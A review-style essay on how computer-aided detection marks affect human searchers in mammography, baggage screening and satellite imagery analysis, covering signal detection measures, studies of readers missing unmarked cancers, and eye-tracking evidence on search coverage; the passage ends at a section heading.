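# Computer-aided detection cues and missed targets in imagery analysis

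## What does a detection cue do, and how is its effect counted?

A detection cue is a mark, score, message or highlight that software uses to alert a person searching an image to a possible target. In radiology, this software is called computer-aided detection (CAD). It marks possible targets on a scan or X-ray, and a person evaluates the marks. CAD for mammograms has been on sale since 1998. Baggage checkpoints also use detection software, and military and intelligence organisations run it on aerial and satellite images.

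The people who receive detection cues do fairly similar work. An imagery analyst searches a satellite image for vehicles, each perhaps a few pixels long, among sheds, containers and shadows that look similar. A radiologist reads a mammogram, a set of breast X-rays, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. A baggage screener has a few seconds to decide whether the X-ray of a bag shows a knife or a gun. Targets are usually rare, and nobody knows beforehand how many an image contains, if any.

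Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the usual routine with mammograms in *Computer Aided Detection*. The radiologist reads the images as normal, then switches on the computer's marks, checks for anything overlooked and revises the verdict if necessary. The marks are designed to help the radiologist notice features. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, distinguish noticing a feature from classifying it, which the design leaves entirely to the radiologist.

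Readers don't keep the two steps separate. Alberdi and colleagues re-examined 5,839 reports that 50 readers had written on 59 cancer cases. They found that readers rated many lesions as more suspicious when the software had marked them, including lesions that the same readers also considered when reading without it. Readers were less likely to detect unmarked cancers, or to think them malignant, than when they used no software. A cue can therefore change how a person interprets unmarked parts of the image, so any count of its effect has to include those parts.

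### From a score to a mark

A detector scores each part of an image by how closely it resembles the targets the detector was built or trained to find. A detector for trucks gives most trucks a high score and most roofs a low one, but some roofs score higher than some trucks. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold, and the detector marks everything that scores above it.

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe this, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a compact account. The theory uses two bell curves of scores, one for places without a target and one for places with a target. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d' (d-prime), which measures how well a person or machine separates targets from non-targets. In the paper's worked case, d' is 2 and places are flagged if they score above a threshold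 half a standard deviation above the peak of the target-free curve. This catches 93% of targets and wrongly flags 31% of non-targets. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation changes those figures to 69% and 7%. Moving the threshold can't improve both figures at once. That takes a better detector, one whose curves overlap less.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) shows the effect of lowering the alarm threshold on a simulated detector of forbidden items in subway baggage. The counts are design figures, which Zhou calculated from settings chosen in advance. Out of 100 bags, 30 contain a forbidden item. At the middle of three quality levels, a detector that flags only the bags with the highest scores catches 17 of the 30 and falsely flags 5 of the 70 harmless bags. Lowering the threshold to include the next band of scores catches 7 more forbidden items,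 for a total of 24, and adds 9 false cues, for a total of 14. Including the band after that, which the detector labelled "Possible safe", catches 4 more items, for a total of 28, and adds 16 false cues, for a total of 30.

Makers of mammography software accept many false marks in order to catch more cancers. Alberdi and colleagues cite a report that the software marks up to 90% of cancers and makes about two marks per woman on average. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so nearly all of those marks are false.

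### The measures

The person looking at the image also answers yes or no, and the same terms apply. Reporting a target that is there is a hit, and failing to report it is a miss. Reporting a target in an image without one is a false alarm. The hit rate, which radiologists call sensitivity, is the share of targets, or of images with a target, that the person correctly reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-free images that the person reports as containing a target, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate.

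What the threshold is to a detector, the criterion is to a person: the amount of evidence he or she demands before saying that a target is present. A person with a lax criterion has many hits and many false alarms, and one with a strict criterion has few of either. Since the hit rate alone can't distinguish sharper eyes from a greater readiness to say yes, one calculates

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

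where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. This only isolates skill from readiness if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the second condition is doubtful for some tasks, and that plain yes-or-no answers give no way of checking it.

Prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of cues that are correct. It depends on the detector and falls as prevalence falls.

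Sensitivity has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse. In a footnote to *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) define it as the share of cancers the machine correctly marks or, for a human reader, the share of cancers the reader recalls. A reader using a detector with 90% sensitivity can recall far fewer than 90% of cancers.

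### Right marks, wrong marks and missing marks

Go back to the analyst and suppose that there is a truck in the picture. If the detector marks the truck, it is a cued target. If the detector leaves the truck without a mark, it is an uncued target. The detector may also mark a shed while the truck stands unmarked somewhere else in the same picture, and this is a miscue. A mark on a shed in a picture that has no truck at all is a false cue. (Most pictures, in most kinds of work, have neither a truck nor a mark.)

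If a study records only whether the person said yes to the image, someone who follows a miscue to a shed and reports it is credited with a hit whenever the image also contains a real target. In the reports that Alberdi and colleagues re-examined, about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer were based on a feature that was not the cancer, and this happened as often with the software as without it. They note that other reasonable rules for matching a reader's mark to a tumour would give different figures. Further tests may still find the tumour in a woman recalled for the wrong feature. But a yes for a satellite image of a whole port gives almost no information about which vehicles the analyst found, so counting by target is safer there.

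### A worked example

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 satellite images contain one vehicle each, a prevalence of 2%. The detector marks 16 of the 20 vehicles and puts a false cue on 98 of the 980 empty images. There are no miscues.

This is a respectable detector, with a hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a d' of about 2.1. Yet only 16 of its 114 marks are correct, a PPV of 14%. Lowering the threshold until it marks 18 of the vehicles would produce 196 false cues, according to the bell curves, and reduce the PPV to 8%.

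Without cues the analyst finds 15 of the 20 vehicles. With cues the analyst finds 17, and the gain comes about like this:

| Vehicles | Number | Hits without cues | Hits with cues | Change in hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 16 | 12 (75%) | 15 (94%) | +19 points |
| Unmarked | 4 | 3 (75%) | 2 (50%) | −25 points |
| All | 20 | 15 (75%) | 17 (85%) | +10 points |

If the cues had only added to what the analyst found alone, the analyst would have reported 19 vehicles, made up of all 16 marked ones and the same 3 unmarked ones. The analyst reported two fewer, leaving out one vehicle that the detector had marked and missing one unmarked vehicle that they had found when working alone.

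The general formula follows from the table. Let m be the share of targets that the detector marks. Then

change in hit rate = m × (change on marked targets) + (1 − m) × (change on unmarked targets)

which here is 0.8 × 18.75 − 0.2 × 25 = 15 − 5 = 10 points. Strigini and colleagues write the underlying sum in terms of misses: the reader's failure rate when the machine succeeds and the rate when it fails, each weighted by how often that happens. Miscued targets belong in the second term, since the detector has left the real target unmarked, though a study with enough of them can give them a term of their own.

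If the two changes stay fixed, the gain outweighs the loss only when m is larger than loss ÷ (gain + loss), which in the example is 25 ÷ 43.75, or 57%. If the detector marked half the vehicles and the analyst reacted to it in the same way, the analyst would do worse than with no detector.

The effect on empty images is counted the same way. A false cue may lead the analyst to report something that isn't there, which raises the false-alarm rate, while the absence of a cue may reassure the analyst that an odd-looking shed is not a target, which lowers it. The first effect is weighted by the share of empty images with a cue and the second by the share without one. Alberdi and colleagues cite some mammography studies in which specificity fell with CAD and others in which it rose.

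Whether the extra hits show better detection depends on how the false alarms change. Suppose the analyst, working alone, wrongly reports 49 of the 980 empty images, or 5%. With a hit rate of 75%, that gives a d' of 2.3. If cues raise the hit rate to 85% and the false alarms stay at 49, d' rises to 2.7, and the analyst separates vehicles from clutter better with the detector than without it. If the false alarms double to 98, d' is still 2.3, and the analyst could have found the same two extra vehicles without the software by being more willing to report a vehicle.

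### Why the unmarked targets need their own baseline

The "with cues" column of the table isn't enough to tell how much harm the cues do. The hit rate in that column is 94% on marked vehicles and 50% on unmarked ones, but the missing marks may not explain the whole difference of 44 points. Suppose the analyst working alone had found 13 of the 16 marked vehicles and 2 of the 4 unmarked ones. The total without cues would still be 15, and the "with cues" column would be the same, but the cues would do no harm. The analyst would find only 2 of the 4 unmarked vehicles either way, because those vehicles were hard to see.

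Only the hit rate on those same four vehicles, seen without cues, can distinguish the two situations. Strigini and colleagues likewise note that, in their own model, the difference between how often a reader fails with correct output and with incorrect output does not measure what the machine adds to unaided reading, because a person given wrong advice may perform differently from a person given none.

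The second situation is probably more realistic, since detectors and people tend to miss the same targets. Alberdi and colleagues found that the software in a British trial mostly marked cancers that readers were likely to recall anyway, and failed to mark most of those that readers missed without it. Shared misses also limit what cues can achieve. In the first version of the example, the analyst and detector both miss only one vehicle, the number expected if their failures were independent (25% × 20% = 5% of 20). In the second version they both miss two, so even an analyst who accepted every correct mark and still found every unmarked vehicle they would have found without cues would find only 18 of the 20.

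The 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues makes the right comparison, using real mammograms. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the software's marks, and 19 other readers judged the same cases without them. Of the 30 cancers, the software marked 10 correctly, marked 11 only in the wrong place and left 9 unmarked. Readers who saw the marks made the correct decision 81% of the time for the correctly marked cancers, 53% for the wrongly marked ones and 21% for the unmarked ones. Readers who didn't see the marks were correct 90%, 66% and 46% of the time on the same three groups.

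The gap in detection between marked and unmarked cancers was 60 points for readers with the software and 44 points for readers who didn't know which cancers it had marked, so most of the 60-point gap arose because the unmarked cancers were harder to detect. The fair estimate of the harm is the drop in detection of unmarked cancers, from 46% without the software to 21% with it, which is still large. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because the two groups were different people who had not been randomly assigned. The group with the software also did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped, though that difference was not statistically significant. If the unaided readers were generally more willing to recall women, and this raised their detection of all cancers by about 9 points, the marks would account for 16 of the 25 points.

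A single value of m also hides differences between targets. Strigini and colleagues give an invented example in which 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. A missing mark makes little difference for an easy cancer, which the reader misses 18% of the time without the mark and 14% with it. For a difficult cancer, the reader's failure rate is 90% without the mark and 40% with it. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Reducing the software's failures on easy cancers to a tenth would lower that rate to 18.7%. The same reduction for difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%, even though they are only a ninth as common.

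That calculation assumes that readers react to a mark, or to its absence, as they did before the software improved. Strigini and colleagues think this assumption is safe only for small improvements, because people who sense that a detector has improved may search less carefully. They also point out that readers in cancer screening see so few cancers, and so few that the software has failed to mark, that they may never notice the improvement.

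## Do radiologists miss more cancers when the software leaves them unmarked?

Readers may be just as slow to notice when a detector gets worse. The 20 readers who used software in the 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues had all recently used the same software in a British clinical trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers in each set of 60 cases. In the 2004 study, it missed two-thirds of the cancers in a set that looked much like the earlier ones. The researchers didn't tell the readers this, and they kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to what the readers were used to. Of the ten readers who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

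The 20 readers who used the software recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% for readers who used it in the earlier trial. The 19 readers who judged the same cases without the software recalled 68%. The gap between the two groups was widest on the nine cancers the software left unmarked, of which readers without the software recalled 46% and readers with it recalled 21%. All 20 readers with the software missed two cancers; six of the other 19 recalled one of these, and four recalled the other.

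Some of the cancers may not have been visible. Six senior readers looked at the images again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their judgements to exclude six cancers as probably undetectable. The hit rates on the remaining unmarked cancers were 54% without the software and 33% with it, a gap nearly as wide as before. But four of the six excluded cancers were unmarked, so the revised comparison depends on only five cancers.

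The readers with the software also raised fewer false alarms, wrongly recalling 6% of healthy women whose images had no marks, compared with 12% for the readers without it. So part of the drop in hits may come from a stricter criterion. On the bell curves, going from 12% false alarms to 6% takes a shift of about 0.4 standard deviations, which would lower the hit rate on unmarked cancers from 46% to about 32%, but it fell to 21%. A stricter criterion could therefore account for about 14 of the 25 points, and the other 11 look like a real loss in the ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue, with d' falling from about 1.1 to 0.75. This split is only a rough estimate because the two groups were different people.

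Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could do harm. A reader might stop searching early because the image has no marks, or might see the cancer, find it ambiguous and take the missing mark as a reason not to recall the patient. They think the second happens at least sometimes. They compared each reader's decisions in the earlier trial with and without the software, and found that it moved readers closer to "no recall" on healthy women those readers had been unsure about. The software was meant to draw attention to cancers, but readers seem to have also used it to clear doubtful cases.

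Taking the absence of a mark as a sign that a case is healthy is sensible most of the time. In the trial, each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and between 6 and 11 unmarked healthy cases, so an unmarked case was a cancer at most a quarter of the time. The habit is much safer in real screening. Suppose that 1 woman in 100 has cancer, and that the software marks 90% of cancers and leaves 30% of healthy cases unmarked. The chance that an unmarked case is a cancer is then about 1 in 300, compared with 1 in 3 in the 2004 set. Readers brought their usual habit to that set and couldn't see that it was less reliable there.

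### Which readers lose

The British trial found no significant effect of the software on readers' sensitivity or specificity. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to see whether gains and losses had cancelled out. The data suit this question well because all 50 readers read all 180 cases with and without the software, in random order.

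The researchers measured the difficulty of each of the 60 cancers by the share of readers who missed it without the software. They measured each reader's skill by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, also without the software. Then they fitted two regression models, one for reading with the software and one for reading without it. Each model estimates the chance that a reader of a given skill recalls a cancer of a given difficulty. The difference between the two estimates is the effect of the software on that kind of reader and cancer.

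With the software, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7). That is about 32 more correct recall decisions in the first group and 13 fewer in the second. These changes partly offset each other, so the average over all readers shows little effect.

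There are good reasons to be careful with the second figure. It is based on about 90 pairs of readings by six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing line between skilled and less skilled readers after looking at a plot of the estimated effects. They call the analysis exploratory. The six were also put in the top group because of their unaided scores, and people picked for high scores tend to do a little worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since readers' skill scores had no significant correlation with their hit rates, but it's hard to be sure with six readers.

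The finding is also about hard cancers, not just unmarked ones. The software marked 27% of the harder cancers and 82% of the easier ones, so the hard and unmarked categories overlap a lot. But when Povyakalo and colleagues applied their grouping to the correctly marked cancers alone, and then to the rest alone, neither result was statistically significant. The reanalysis fits the idea that missing marks hurt good readers' performance, but it didn't test that idea directly.

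It makes sense that the software could harm good readers' performance more, because the lack of a mark can only cause a reader to miss a cancer they would otherwise have recalled. On the harder cancers, the six better readers recalled 40% without the software and the other 44 recalled 29%.

### Experienced readers with a recent system

The software in those studies dates from the early 2000s. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test of a newer system. The study's ten readers came from the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged 60 cases without AI or any marks on the images, then judged the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI product made by Lunit. The AI scored regions for suspicion from 0 to 100 and displayed those that scored 10 or more. An eye tracker recorded where the readers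 looked.

The researchers included many AI mistakes in the set. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

| Cases on which the AI was wrong | Number | Measure | Median without AI | Median with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers it missed | 14 | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases it marked | 14 | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the number the typical reader recalled fell from 10 to 5 or 6. People could mostly see these cancers, whereas in the 2004 study readers without software found fewer than half of the unmarked ones. A screening programme most needs a human reader for these cases, because the AI has missed them.

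In the second row, readers raised fewer false alarms with the false marks on the screen than without them, the opposite of what one would expect. The low display threshold may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of the study's healthy cases, which the AI had marked in three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Without AI, six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman, and with AI only two did. A score of 10 means that the software found very little there, and a worried reader may well take it as reassurance.

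Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, so again a stricter criterion could account for part of the result. The false-alarm rate on the marked healthy cases fell from 79% to 61%, a shift of about half a standard deviation. Applied to the missed cancers, that shift would take the hit rate from 71% to about 51%, and the remaining 12 points would need another explanation. (This is cruder than the sum for the 2004 study. It uses medians, and it carries a shift measured on marked healthy images over to cancers that the AI had missed.)

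The order of reading is a bigger problem. Every reader worked without AI first and with AI second, and no group read the cases twice without AI. If readers had become stricter about whom to recall by the second round, out of boredom or after reflecting on how many women they had recalled in the first, the results would have moved in the same two directions. Remembering the cases would more likely have helped readers than hurt them, and six weeks is long enough to forget most mammograms. A 32-point drop seems too large for order alone to explain, but the design doesn't allow an estimate of how much order contributed.

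The result is more believable because the 2004 study, which has a different weakness, also found a drop in detection of the cancers that the software had missed. Its readers with and without the software were different people, while the 2026 study used the same people for both. But each reader in the 2004 study saw the set only once, so order can't explain the difference. The drop was about 18 points in the 2004 study, counting cancers marked only in the wrong place along with the unmarked ones, and 32 points in the 2026 study.

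### What the eyes did

The eye tracker counted fixations, the short pauses when the eye rests on one spot. On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. Fixations also became slightly shorter in one group of cases, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but published accounts disagree about which group. AuntMinnie reports the change for the cancers that the AI missed, while the conference abstract by Taib and colleagues reports it for the healthy cases that the AI marked. The abstract is right, because the full paper in *Radiology*, as quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attributes the change to "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks.

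According to the passages Hall quotes, correct AI output didn't change fixation behaviour. Taib and colleagues take the lower fixation rate to mean that readers searched less hard when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so missed cancers.

A lower fixation rate may explain some of the missed cancers, but the drop was small. Readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second and recalled 45% fewer of the cancers. The rate also doesn't show whether readers never looked at a cancer or looked at it and dismissed it. Since they recalled fewer healthy women as well, they probably saw and dismissed at least some of the cancers they missed. The difference matters because telling people to look at the whole image only helps with cancers they haven't looked at.

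### Wrong advice is a different error

The software in the studies discussed so far marks locations on the image. Some systems also suggest an assessment, and *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when that suggestion is wrong. In the study, 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for describing a breast image and deciding on the next step. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers had written but presented as the output of an AI system. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

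The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

| Readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops look much worse than those in the other studies, but they compare accuracy with right advice to accuracy with wrong advice, so they combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. They don't show how often the same radiologists would have chosen the correct category with no advice. A reader given a wrong category also has to reject it to be right, while a reader looking at an unmarked cancer has no suggestion to reject. I expect a wrong category to mislead readers more than a missing mark does, though no experiment here compares the two on the same images.

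The two sets of results on experience seem to conflict. The least experienced readers suffered most in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but the most skilled suffered most in the reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues. Part of the explanation is that experience and skill aren't the same thing, and a reader with 20 years of experience can still be average. The loss also depends on how readily a person follows the software and how often that person would have been right without it. Novices may follow it more readily, while experts have more correct answers to lose. Neither experience nor skill fully protected anyone, and the results from the ten experienced NHS readers are further evidence of that.

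People don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader judged mammograms after a first opinion from either an AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. For a screening programme that already uses two readers, it may be fairer to compare a mistaken AI with a mistaken colleague, who can also mislead the second reader. But the AI had lower specificity than the human first readers, so many of its errors were false alarms, which the NHS readers were good at dismissing. It's less clear that second readers would be as quick to correct an AI that had passed a cancer as normal.

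### From test sets to real screening

All of these experiments had a much higher proportion of cancers than screening clinics do. Cancers made up half of the cases in the 2004 experiment and two-thirds in the NHS study, but fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer. The software was also wrong much more often than usual, on 28 of the 60 cases in the NHS study.

Prevalence can't explain the difference between reading with and without software, since both conditions used the same images. It can make the difference larger or smaller, and it isn't obvious which. Readers who see one cancer after another may become quick to recall, which would raise their unaided hit rate and leave more room for it to drop when they use the software. The NHS readers were quick to recall on some cases, since their unaided specificity was 21% on the healthy cases that the AI marked. But readers who catch the software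 making mistakes all day have reason to trust it less. They could trust it more in a clinic, where they might go weeks without seeing it miss a cancer. Taib and colleagues also note that their readers had little experience of working with AI.

The overall effect depends even more on the share of cancers that the AI misses. If it misses 10%, a 32-point drop in radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which a gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset. In the NHS set, where the AI missed 35%, the gain would have to be about 17 points. A study can therefore show serious harm on the cancers the AI misses even if the software does more good than harm in practice. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which used 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, found higher overall accuracy with AI. Diagnostic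 Imaging (2025) gives the sensitivities as 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, a difference that was not significant.

Mistakes in these experiments couldn't harm a patient, either. A reader who misses a cancer in a test set doesn't have to explain it to anyone, and no colleague reads the case afterwards. This might make readers careless, or too ready to recall patients, since an unnecessary recall has no consequences. Trials with real patients avoid this problem but measure the whole programme. In the trial that HealthDay reports, with about 106,000 women, cancers surfaced between screening rounds no more often with AI support than with ordinary double reading (1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, respectively). That is reassuring about the total, but it doesn't show how often radiologists working alone would have found a cancer that the AI missed.

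### Do warnings help?

A simple instruction doesn't seem to be enough to keep readers from missing unmarked cancers. Readers in the British trial were told to look at the films in the normal way before checking the software's output, and saw examples of cases where the software often marks the wrong place. Readers in the 2004 study had the same instructions and still missed most of the unmarked cancers.

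Laboratory experiments are more encouraging. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, summarising work on simulated cancer searches, notes that inaccurate CAD increases the number of missed cancers and that what people are told about the software affects how much they over-rely on it. The strength of the message appears to matter. A mild statement about the software's faults made no difference, while a stronger warning reduced over-reliance and kept the benefit of correct marks. It is unclear how long such a warning would last, since a radiologist who then sees the software get hundreds of cases right has good reason to disregard it.

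According to Inside Precision Medicine, Dratsch and colleagues suggest showing readers how confident the system is in each output and teaching them how it reaches its answers. A confidence score could help with a doubtful mark or category, but it's of little use for a cancer the software has left unmarked, because there is no mark to attach the score to. The NHS readers saw a score on every mark, but regions that scored below 10 had nothing on them.

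Clinics can check the software instead of trying to change how radiologists read. In an editorial on the NHS study, which Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represent its own patients. She argues that even experienced radiologists who are used to the AI performing well might overlook a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. The 2004 questionnaires support her view. Readers could take a long time to notice that the software had started missing two-thirds of cancers.

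The study team advises vendors to choose thresholds that minimise missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. In the same passage, which AuntMinnie quotes, the team says this should not increase the number of marks, because reading took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. Cases with more marks may also have more to look at. A threshold can't both minimise missed cancers and avoid adding marks, and the display threshold in this study was already low, at 10 out of 100.

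## Do people search less of an image when it carries cues?

An analyst can miss a truck that no cue marks by never looking at it, or by looking at it and mistaking it for a shed. Eye trackers can roughly distinguish the two cases because they record where on the screen the eyes rest and for how long.

### Sorting misses by where the eyes went

Radiologists still classify misses with a scheme that Kundel and Nodine devised while recording the eyes of people searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes three types of error. A miss is a search error if the eyes never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away. It is a recognition error if they rested within that distance for less than 600 milliseconds, meaning that the radiologist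 didn't pick the nodule out from the background. It is a decision error if they stayed longer, because the radiologist presumably noticed the nodule and rejected it. Search errors made up about 30% of the misses, recognition errors 25% and decision errors 45%.

So the radiologists had looked at or near most of the nodules they missed. But the proportions of search and recognition errors differ a lot between tasks. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in virtual flights through a colon scan, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. With tiny calcium specks in three-dimensional breast images, the two kinds of error were equally common.

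The 600-millisecond cut-off is also rather arbitrary. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off may put some misses in the wrong group. A radiologist could look at a faint nodule for 700 milliseconds without recognising it. The line between looking and not looking is just as arbitrary, since a person can notice a bright truck far from the point of gaze and miss a faint one close to it.

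### How much of the image counts as searched

The same problem affects search coverage, the share of an image that falls within a set distance of the points where the eyes rested. Researchers have to choose that distance, and the useful width of vision depends on the image. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* puts it at 5 degrees for chest X-rays and 2.7 degrees for CT scans, which a reader scrolls through slice by slice. Area grows with the square of the width, so each fixation on an X-ray counts as covering about 3.4 times as much area as one on a CT slice.

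A very wide circle hides real differences between people because everyone appears to have searched the whole image, while a very narrow one counts regions as unsearched even if the person saw them well enough to rule them out.

The same lung cancer review found a strong association between coverage and correct detections. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* describes two ways of searching a chest CT. "Scanners" look over a whole slice before moving to the next, while "drillers" keep their eyes on one quarter of the lung and scroll quickly through its depth. Drillers covered more of the lung and found more nodules, but they also tended to have more experience, which could explain both differences.

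According to *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, people have poor memory for which areas they have already searched, and often look at the same items repeatedly before finding a simple target. So an analyst who feels sure of having searched the whole scene may well be wrong.

### A simulated detector in the laboratory

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tracked people's eyes while they searched artificial displays with and without a simulated CAD system. The system circled 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors (items that resemble targets), giving it a d' of about 2, similar to that of the invented vehicle detector described earlier.

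In the first experiment, people found 81% of the targets without CAD. With CAD, they found 97% of the marked targets and 56% of the unmarked ones. Targets that a real detector leaves unmarked are often harder to see, but the researchers simulated these marks, so there is no particular reason to expect that here. The 81% should therefore be a fair baseline for both groups.

The marks added 16 points to the hit rate on three-quarters of the targets and took 25 points off the rest:

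change in hit rate = 0.75 × 16 − 0.25 × 25 = 12 − 6.25 = 5.75 points

The extra misses among unmarked targets cancelled about half of what the marks gained. If neither effect changed in size, the overall hit rate would fall whenever the detector marked fewer than 25 ÷ (16 + 25), or about 61%, of the targets. Many detectors mark a smaller share than that on images unlike the ones they were trained on.

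The gain in d' was not reliable. This is only weak evidence against the marks, since raising hits from 81% to 87% with steady false alarms would add only about 0.24 to d', which a small experiment can easily fail to detect. But it leaves open the possibility that people with CAD were just more willing to say yes.

The eye-tracking data show that some of the extra misses were search errors, because people with CAD more often never looked at the unmarked targets. Yet they spent as long on the displays as people without CAD and covered almost as much of them (40.5% compared with 42.4%). The difference in coverage disappeared when the analysis counted a wider area around each fixation.

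Such a small drop in coverage can't explain the misses by itself. If hits had fallen in proportion to coverage, people would have found about 77% of the unmarked targets, not 56%. They may have looked at nearly as much of the display but at the wrong parts, going back over the circled items and passing over others. Coverage may also have dropped much more on the displays where the target was unmarked, which wouldn't be visible in the average.

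In the second experiment, the targets were easy to find but hard to identify, and CAD did not make people miss significantly more of the unmarked ones. This suggests that a missing mark does the most harm when people depend on marks to know where to look. If every candidate already stands out, people look at each one whether or not it is circled.

Participants could still have treated a missing circle as evidence that an item was not a target. With this detector, 25% of targets and 90% of distractors had no circle, so its absence cuts the odds that an item is a target to less than a third. Anyone who took that into account would have rejected more of the unmarked targets, but the experiment found no clear sign of this. Radiologists seem to behave differently, since the mammogram readers described earlier probably did dismiss some unmarked features they had seen. Perhaps people need long experience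 with a detector to learn that unmarked items are usually harmless. The experiment may also have missed a small increase in such rejections.

Analysts do both kinds of work. Searching a wide satellite scene for a few small vehicles is closer to the first experiment, and deciding whether a plainly visible vehicle is a tank or a lorry is closer to the second. If the results carry over, missing cues will harm performance more when analysts are searching.

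### Less coverage and better reading

Radiologists using a recent AI system also covered less of the image, but they read it more accurately. Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of the 12 radiologists in the study of 150 mammograms mentioned earlier, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. The radiologists covered 11.1% of the breast without AI and 9.5% with it, where coverage includes everything within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. They looked at the region of the cancer for 4.4 seconds without AI and 5.4 seconds with it.

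The area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on how suspicious a case must look before readers recall the patient, so the gain isn't just a greater willingness to recall patients.

Without AI, the same readers recalled 82% of the cancers with a coverage of only 11% of the breast. Either they could see a good deal outside the 2.5-degree circles, or something at the edge of their vision drew their eyes to the right places. The other 89% was therefore not simply unsearched, and a drop of 1.6 points in coverage needn't mean that readers saw less.

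Gommers and colleagues call the result a more efficient search, which is one reasonable reading. If the AI marks every cancer, readers can skip some of the rest of the breast without missing one, but any cancers the AI fails to mark lie in the part that readers now skip. Average coverage would fall in both situations, and average accuracy could rise as long as the AI missed few cancers.

To distinguish efficient search from neglect, a study needs the baseline described earlier, in which readers assess the same unmarked cancers with and without AI, and a record of whether they looked at those cancers. If they look at fewer with AI and also recall fewer, they are neglecting the unmarked parts of the image. Average coverage and AUC can't show this because they combine marked and unmarked cancers.

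Neglect would also have been hard to detect in this set of examinations, because the AI read them so well that readers would lose little by following it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, one of the three researchers behind the 2012 experiments. Wolfe notes that the AI alone did better than the readers did with its help, and that at one setting it would have flagged all the cancers and half of the healthy cases.

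The way the AI's results appeared on screen probably mattered too. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers began their usual search with the AI's overall risk category in mind, and saw marks on particular regions only after clicking a button. This would explain why readers didn't look at the cancer any sooner with AI (3.8 seconds with it and 3.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance).

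The AI's overall risk rating may also have reduced coverage. AuntMinnie shows an examination of a healthy woman whom the AI rated as low risk. One radiologist's gaze covered 12.3% of her breasts without AI and 9.2% with it, even though there was no high-scoring region to draw the radiologist's attention. Gommers told RSNA, in *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, that low scores probably reassured readers and let them move faster through clearly normal cases.

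### When marks make people look at more

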